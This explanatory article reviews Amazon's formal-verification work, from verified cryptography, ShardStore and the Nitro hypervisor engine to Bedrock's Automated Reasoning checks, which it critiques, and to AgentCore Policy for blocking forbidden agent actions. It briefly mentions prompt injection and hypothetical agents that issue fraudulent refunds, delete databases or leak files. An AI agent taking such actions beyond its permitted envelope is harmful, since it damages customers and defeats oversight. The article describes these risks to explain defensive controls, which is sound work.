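The speed comes from the optimizations, which a team could have made without proofs. But a mistake in a carry might affect one input in billions, and random tests would almost certainly miss it. Cook says that before the group's proofs, releasing such changes often required months of review.

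Cook's other two cases are weaker. He says the authorization engine became 50% faster, but that was a complete rewrite of an old program. In the third case, a formal specification helped engineers trace a stubborn bug in the index that S3 uses to find customers' files. They now ship improvements every one or two months instead of about once a quarter, but Cook gives no figure for how fast the code runs.

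Later cryptographic work mostly supports him. Amazon Science found that verified code for two popular elliptic-curve algorithms ran 86% faster on average across three processors. The team then turned to ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on encryption keys that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* explains that the work is urgent because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such computers exist. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports that the verified version, built in the open-source project mlkem-native, runs 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as earlier code on Graviton chips.

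On the other hand, *Formally verified AES-XTS*, which describes the largest proof in s2n-bignum at the time, reports speeds that were about the same or slightly better. Amazon didn't ship a faster version of its RSA code because the team found it hard to verify. That version used SLOTHY, a program that searches for the best order of instructions, and raised the RSA gains to between 95% and 120% for two of the key sizes. Amazon has since verified SLOTHY's output for ML-KEM.

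None of these comparisons is between verified code and unverified code that experts had optimized equally hard. They support the claim that proofs make it safer and quicker to release aggressive optimizations, which is narrower than Cook's claim.

The early proofs also did not cover timing. If code takes longer for some keys than for others, an attacker who measures its running time may be able to work out the key. For RSA, the engineers relied on strict coding rules and spot checks. By May 2026, AWS (2026) listed constant running time among the properties that its HOL Light proofs establish for the assembly code in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a related signature method. For the C code in the same libraries, it lists 384 CBMC proofs, which cover memory and type safety but not whether the code computes the right answer.

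### ShardStore

Storage software is much larger than a cryptographic routine, and it has to survive power cuts. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) described how they checked ShardStore, the program that writes customers' files to disk in S3. It had over 40,000 lines of Rust code at the time. Most of them worked at AWS, some while also holding university posts. AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale* says that S3 has its own automated reasoning group, so the credit belongs to that group rather than to Cook's original team.

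Bornholt and colleagues decided against a full proof of ShardStore because verified storage systems elsewhere had needed three to ten times as much proof as code, and ShardStore's engineers were changing its code constantly. They wanted checks that the engineers could maintain without help from specialists, and accepted that such checks might miss bugs.

The specification is a second, much simpler program, called a reference model. For example, ShardStore's index spreads its data across memory and disk in an elaborate structure, while its model is an ordinary lookup table that behaves the same way from the outside. Together, the models contain about 1% as much code as ShardStore.

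A test generates a random series of operations, such as storing, reading and deleting data, runs them on both programs and compares the results. The team runs tens of millions of these series before each release. When one fails, the tool removes operations until only those needed to cause the failure remain. It cut one series from 61 operations to six and the data written from 226 kilobytes to two bytes.

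The comparison has to be looser after a crash, because a storage system is allowed to lose data it has not finished saving. The tests simulate crashes and check that everything ShardStore had reported as saved is still there. To test tasks that run at the same time, the team used Loom, which checks every possible order of steps in small pieces of code, and built Shuttle, which samples orders at random in larger ones.

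Loom found one bug before code review. One background task had written new data to a section of the disk but had not yet recorded its location. A second task, which frees up space, scanned that section, found no record of the data and discarded it. The first task then recorded the location of data that no longer existed.

The checks stopped 16 problems from reaching customers: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving simultaneous tasks. Most could have lost or corrupted data. At least two of the 16 were errors in the reference models, so at most 14 were bugs in ShardStore's own code.

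Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* claims "nearly all of the benefits" of formal proof for about 14% more code, which is generous on both counts. By the line counts of Bornholt and colleagues, the models and checks amount to 20% of the size of the program. They also describe a bug that their tests missed and a human reviewer found. The test settings had made a cache so large that the faulty code never ran. They also had no effective way to check crashes that happen while several tasks are running, as real crashes often do.

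### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon attempted a full proof for the software that isolates customers from one another. A hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, which may belong to different customers. At the end of 2025, AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component of its hypervisor, and has since released it on all servers with its Graviton5 chips. The engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use. If an entry wrongly gave two customers the same memory, one could read the other's data.

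The rest of the hypervisor can reach customers' data only through requests to the engine, so a proof about this one component can protect customers from mistakes in the others. According to the team's announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, engineers designed the component for verification from the start. They wrote it in Rust and proved it correct in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL.

According to Saidi in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proofs show that the code has no memory errors, never crashes with a runtime error, and handles each verified request as specified. Most importantly, they show that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data. So far the proofs cover the requests that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and they depend on the Rust compiler and the hardware working correctly.

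Amazon calls this the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, and *Isabelle/HOL*, an April 2026 article about the project, repeats the claim. The description is too broad, because the proofs concern one component and do not yet cover all of it. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs. Until it does, outsiders must rely on Amazon's account of the result.

The models and proofs totaled about 260,000 lines according to the announcement, and 330,000 according to later slides (AWS, 2026). Amazon has also begun to use Verus, an open-source tool that automatically checks Rust code against a mathematical specification. Parno (2026) says in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* that Amazon applies it to key components of the engine.

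### What became of the 2019 obstacles

Cook's 2019 list of open problems, as CPS-VO recorded it, began with the gap between models and code. Amazon has narrowed it mainly by reasoning about the code itself, as it does with s2n-bignum's machine code. ShardStore's models are in the same code base as the program, and changing one without the other breaks the build. The gap remains for designs that span many machines. S3's engineers modelled some of these in a separate language, P, and in 2021 Bornholt and colleagues were still looking for ways to connect P to their Rust code.

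Maintaining the proofs has become easier for some projects than for others. The s2n proofs needed few repairs because they check what each function computes, so programmers can often rewrite a function's internals without breaking its proof. The authorization engine's proofs broke much more often. Saidi says AWS will maintain the Nitro proofs as it adds features, which may take a lot of work because they are 330,000 lines long.

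Cook's list also included the difficulty of the tools and the lack of support for Rust. Engineers can now verify Rust code with Verus or with Kani, a model checker that the Nitro team used. ShardStore's checks run like ordinary Rust tests, and *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key value Storage Node*, a later slide deck on the project, reports that a third of ShardStore's engineers had written their own models or checks. This has eased the shortage of experts for the lighter methods. HOL Light and Isabelle still require specialists, although AI has recently begun to write some proofs.

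### The outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, an Amazon database that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that the whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Customers also had trouble starting new virtual machines and running programs on other services.

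Amazon's analysis, which InfoQ (2025) quotes, traced the failure to a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks run. The error was in the system that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that one program plans how to direct traffic and three others, called enactors, carry out the plans. In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary and transcript of a talk, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team says that, after unusual delays, an enactor installed an out-of-date plan. The system immediately deleted that plan as stale, which left DynamoDB's name without an address.

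The bug resembles one Loom caught in ShardStore, where one task also deleted something another was using. But a proof or check helps only with the component and property it covers. The proofs about encryption and isolation do not cover whether a directory entry is empty, and the ShardStore team had explicitly left availability out of its checks. Howard named formal modelling among the lessons of the outage.

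## The turn to generative AI and agents

The group's move into generative AI began with existing customers. Regulated financial firms such as Goldman Sachs and Bridgewater had liked Amazon's "provable security", and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 they wanted to use language models. Cook told Pavlus that they still wanted to keep "one small thing", which was trust. Language models can state falsehoods as fluently as facts, an error known as hallucination. In *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*, Cook (2025) called hallucination fundamental to how these models work, which would mean that someone has to check their output. He even called it their greatest asset, because it lets them link distant ideas.

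In the summer of 2023 Cook, the AWS scientist Nadia Labai and others built a prototype that compared a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. Labai says that Amazon's senior leaders "went nuts for it". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) announced a trial version of the product, Automated Reasoning checks, in December 2024, and AWS made it generally available on 6 August 2025. It is one of a set of safeguards in Bedrock, the AWS service that gives businesses access to AI models.

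Cook initially reported to the head of security, but by late 2025 he reported to Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks as well as answering questions). Pavlus doesn't say when Cook moved or who moved with him. At least some automated reasoning work stayed in security. Cook told Werner that in 2025 the AWS security team, under Amy Herzog, rolled out an analysis across Amazon that determines where data can flow within a service. It enforces rules such as "credentials are never logged" and "all data at rest is encrypted". Cook likes to use the second rule to show how hard specifications are to write.

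### How a check works

A customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. A language model splits it into passages and turns them into variables and if-then rules that a solver can read. Amazon calls the result a policy, though it has nothing to do with access policies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule about parental leave:

isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12 → eligibleForParentalLeave

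A person then reviews the rules. The software displays them in English using fixed templates, because a language model could change their meaning. The reviewer also judges whether scenarios generated by the software could really happen. According to AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), the reviewer can add sample questions and answers, each with its expected verdict, and rerun them whenever the rules change.

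Once the chatbot is running, language models translate each exchange into the same variables. Suppose an employee writes that she is full-time, has been there for 18 months and would like to take parental leave. Her question supplies two premises, isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18. The chatbot's answer, "Yes, you are eligible", supplies the claim. The solver combines the premises with the rules and returns a verdict:

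- Valid, if the claim must be true;
- Invalid, if the claim must be false;
- Satisfiable, if the claim could be true or false;
- Impossible, if the premises contradict the rules.

Here the verdict is Valid, and the tool returns the rule that proves it. If the chatbot had answered no, the verdict would have been Invalid.

Suppose she has been there for only six months and the chatbot still says yes. The verdict is only Satisfiable, because the rule makes some people eligible without excluding anyone else. To get Invalid, the customer needs to add a second rule stating that nobody else is eligible. Most people reading a handbook would assume this, but a solver can't infer it from the first rule.

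Solvers do best when several rules interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. A visitor over 65 has $35.40, and a chatbot tells her that this is not enough. Her 40% discount reduces the price to $22.50, but a $10 processing fee and 10% tax bring the total to $35.75. However, the park also sells $1 admission credits for 60 cents each. Using them cuts her discount to 25%, which raises the price to about $38.13 with the fee but before tax, but she can pay $15 of that with credits that cost her $9. With tax, she spends $35.34 in total, so she has enough to enter.

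The solver found this route and returned Satisfiable. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer, though newer models may well get it right.

### When the translation is wrong

The main objection to the product is that the solver is sound but the translation isn't. AWS acknowledges this in its documentation and tells customers who get a strange result to suspect the translation first.

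The leave policy shows how a wrong answer can pass. Suppose the company has added the second rule, so only full-time employees with more than 12 months' service qualify. A full-time employee says she has worked there for two years, and the chatbot wrongly tells her she isn't eligible. A correct translation sets tenureMonths to 24, and the verdict is Invalid. But AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns that if the variable's description doesn't specify the unit, the translation may set it to 2. The solver then correctly proves that someone with two months' service isn't eligible, and returns Valid for the chatbot's wrong answer.

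The rules can also omit a relevant detail. In another AWS example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late on the strength of a forged doctor's note, and the claim might pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The tool will probably list the fake note among the things it couldn't translate, but the customer's software has to check that list.

Amazon's main defence against mistranslation is to have three language models translate everything separately. A solver then checks whether their translations mean the same thing, even if they are written differently. By default, the tool reports that the translation is ambiguous unless all three agree. Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning* gives the example of a benefit for anyone whose contract is for at least 20% of full-time hours. An employee says, "I spend 20% of my time at work", and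 mentions having taken time off last year. The 20% may or may not refer to the employee's contracted hours, so the chatbot can ask.

The solver compares the translations themselves and not just the verdicts, which matters because a wrong translation can lead to the right verdict by luck. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper about safeguards for AI agents, cites research on detecting errors of this kind. But agreement doesn't help if all three models make the same mistake, and a vague description of tenureMonths could easily mislead all of them.

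Another defence is to show people what the logic means. Cook told Software Engineering Daily that software can pick out the interesting corner cases in a formula and describe them in ordinary language. For the leave policy, one such case is an employee with exactly 12 months' service, who doesn't qualify. A manager who knows no logic can tell whether the company intended that. This helps to get the rules right, but it won't catch later errors in how a model interprets an employee's question.

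Reviewing the rules can also expose problems in the original document. An and colleagues tried the tool on Ryanair's refund policy, which denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated but makes exceptions in a later passage. The first set of rules didn't connect the two passages, so the tool returned "Impossible" for a question from someone who had been denied boarding, along with the two conflicting rules.

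### The 99% claim

AWS promised "up to 99% verification accuracy" when it launched the product, and was still advertising the figure in June 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*, 2026). The launch announcement doesn't describe any test. The closest published evidence is the paper by An and colleagues, who include Cook and mostly work at AWS. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted the paper's first version in November 2025, three months after the launch.

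The paper reports a figure it calls soundness. Logicians use that word for a property that a tool either has or lacks, but here it is a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

The test used ConditionalQA, an existing set of questions and human-written answers about policy documents. The team made wrong answers by altering right ones mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or changing a yes to a no. The resulting set had 563 answers, about a third of them wrong. The tool checked each answer three times and approved a wrong answer in 10 of the 1,689 checks, for a soundness of 99.4%.

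This measure favors tools that approve few answers. A program that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would still score 67%, because two-thirds of the answers were right. An and colleagues acknowledge this bias and also report other measures. The tool approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and 42.4% of all its decisions were right.

The figures also allow a comparison with language models that simply read the document and judged the answer:

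| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's tool, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's tool, one translation | 27 | 317 | 7.8% |
| Language model judging three times, all must agree | 30 | 366 | 7.6% |
| One language model, with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 7.3% |

About one in 18 approvals was wrong, while a customer who reads "99% accuracy" probably expects one in 100. With a single translation, the tool's approvals were no more reliable than those of a language model working without a solver. Requiring three translations to agree removed almost two-thirds of the wrong approvals, but also almost half of the correct ones.

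An and colleagues defend that trade-off by arguing that a bank has a serious problem if it wrongly promises a customer an interest-free loan, whereas an answer that fails the check can go to a member of staff or back to the chatbot for another try. In a test on policies from six businesses, a language model revised its rejected answers using the tool's feedback, and the share approved rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. The same tool checked the revisions, so the test doesn't establish how many of the new approvals were correct.

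Nobody had reviewed the rules in the main test, and review seems to help a lot. After reviewers worked on the Ryanair policy for several hours, correct answers approved rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But only 18 of the test answers were wrong, and the reviewers had used some of the tests while improving the rules.

Outsiders have checked little of this, and they cannot repeat the main test because the altered data isn't public. An and colleagues also concede that mechanical alterations may not resemble the mistakes real chatbots make. In tecRacer's *The cure?* (2025), a consultant tried the product on an imaginary insurer that covers attacks by vampires and zombies. The product returned Valid in one run and ambiguous in another for nearly the same question about a client with 51 zombies. An ambiguous result is at least a safe failure, but the trial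 was far too small to yield an error rate.

### What the checks don't cover

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* claims less for the checks than the advertising does. They work only in English and only on complete answers, so a chatbot can't display its reply word by word as it writes. They don't detect off-topic answers or protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. The checks only report their findings and leave the customer's software to decide whether to block an answer. Each check adds an average delay of five to 15 seconds, according to An and colleagues.

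The quality of the results also depends on how well the customer has defined the policy, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), which introduced tools that help customers improve their rules with less manual work.

Cook thinks the method suits questions that have right and wrong answers. His examples on Software Engineering Daily include whether a two-family building needs sprinklers and whether a payment violates a tax strategy. He finds it harder to imagine using it to decide whether a poem is good. Even a building code may not settle every question, because it combines rules from different years that can conflict. Cook told Werner that getting people to agree on what rules mean is one of the field's biggest challenges, and that Amazon faced this problem when defining exactly what its own access policies mean.

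### From answers to actions

An agent can issue refunds or delete a database, so its mistakes can do harm before anyone notices them. Cook asked Pavlus to imagine an agent in charge of rockets: "will it launch rockets when we're not supposed to?" He also points out that fear of jail stops many people from breaking the law but has no effect on an agent.

In December 2025 AWS previewed Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the company's platform for running agents. Policy checks the actions an agent proposes and blocks those that the customer's rules forbid. This is easier in one respect than checking a chatbot, because a proposed refund, for example, typically arrives as structured data with an amount and an account number, so there is less free text to misread.

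The check is still limited to the facts available to it. Pavlus gives the example of an agent that issues refunds in response to fraudulent requests. A rule can block a refund for an order that doesn't exist, but it can't detect whether a customer is lying about a broken vase. In a guide for startups, AWS promises control of agents' actions "with full coverage", which can only mean coverage of what the rules describe.

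Some harms come from a series of steps that are each acceptable. An agent may need to read customers' files and send emails, but it shouldn't email the files to a stranger. Cook therefore wants specifications that cover the order of events, or what a group of agents does together. For instance, a bank might want proof that its agents never pass information between its consumer and investment businesses. He told Werner that the way to prove this is to restrict each agent to an "envelope" of permitted behaviour, and then reason about how these behaviours combine.

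Cook showed Pavlus a demonstration that turns written safety rules into a flowchart of what an agent can and cannot do. Cook called it a "concept car", though some of its ideas went into the AgentCore product. He also suggested that companies replay an agent's past actions under a new rule before adopting it, to see how much legitimate work the rule would have blocked.

### Checking code in the age of AI

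Cook argues that asking people to read everything their agents write won't work, because someone with a thousand agents writing code will miss things. He would rather have people state what must be true of the code and let software check it. Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, is one attempt at this. Pavlus reported in late 2025 that Amazon planned for an agent inside Kiro, called Auto, to use formal logic to help ensure that generated code matches what the person specified.

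The group's older proofs have also become useful for checking code changed by AI agents. If an agent changes code that Amazon has already verified, engineers can run the existing tools on the new version. Cook told Werner that this lets Amazon use AI programming tools with more confidence on its most critical security software.

Most code has no such proofs, and evaluators usually judge an AI's programming by running its solutions against tests. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) introduced an open-source tool in November that converts existing test suites into formal-verification tasks to catch faulty solutions that tests miss.

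Later that month AWS announced Project C2, short for Code Confidence, which combines language models and automated reasoning to look for bugs. Brooker (2026) reports in *Project C2* that it found more than 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects, and that AWS shared fixes with the projects' maintainers. Many of the bugs involved tasks running at the same time, as did the race condition behind the DynamoDB outage of October 2025. When three machines use Paxos, a standard method, to agree on a single value, they can exchange messages in over 90,000 different orders even if no message is lost, and a bug may appear in only a few of those orders. AWS is also using C2 on its own services, including DynamoDB, and has opened it to a limited number of customers.

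Amazon promises "rare bugs the most advanced models miss" in its headline. Brooker bases that comparison on AWS's "experience" that agents can't diagnose and fix subtle bugs in distributed systems, even with the best models. The 800 bugs are good evidence that C2 finds real problems, but they don't show how many a model alone would have found. Settling that would require running the same model on the same 22 projects with and without the reasoning tools, using a similar amount of computing, and counting the confirmed bugs and false alarms from each.

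### Proofs without the experts

Language models are also changing how Amazon produces proofs. Cook told Software Engineering Daily that he once had about five people who could use the most demanding theorem provers, and they sat at a terminal guiding the tools through each proof. Now they hand the search for proofs to AI agents and run thousands of these jobs at once. Cook says productivity has risen a thousandfold, which he didn't expect to see in his lifetime. He offers no measurements to support the number, though running thousands of searches in parallel would make a very large gain plausible.

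Cook says that solvers remain far better than language models at checking access policies and networks, so the models call the solvers for that work. The models help most with programs that contain loops. To prove something about a loop, an engineer usually needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. In a program that adds up a list of numbers one at a time, a suitable invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the numbers read so far. When the list runs out, the total must therefore be correct. Older tools often failed to find invariants for complicated loops. Cook says that a language model can now write the code and suggest the invariant at the same time, and that it does "a pretty good job".

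A bad suggestion does little harm, because a theorem prover such as Lean rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it. But it will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Cook still wants people to decide what agents and programs may do, and software to show them examples of what their rules would allow.
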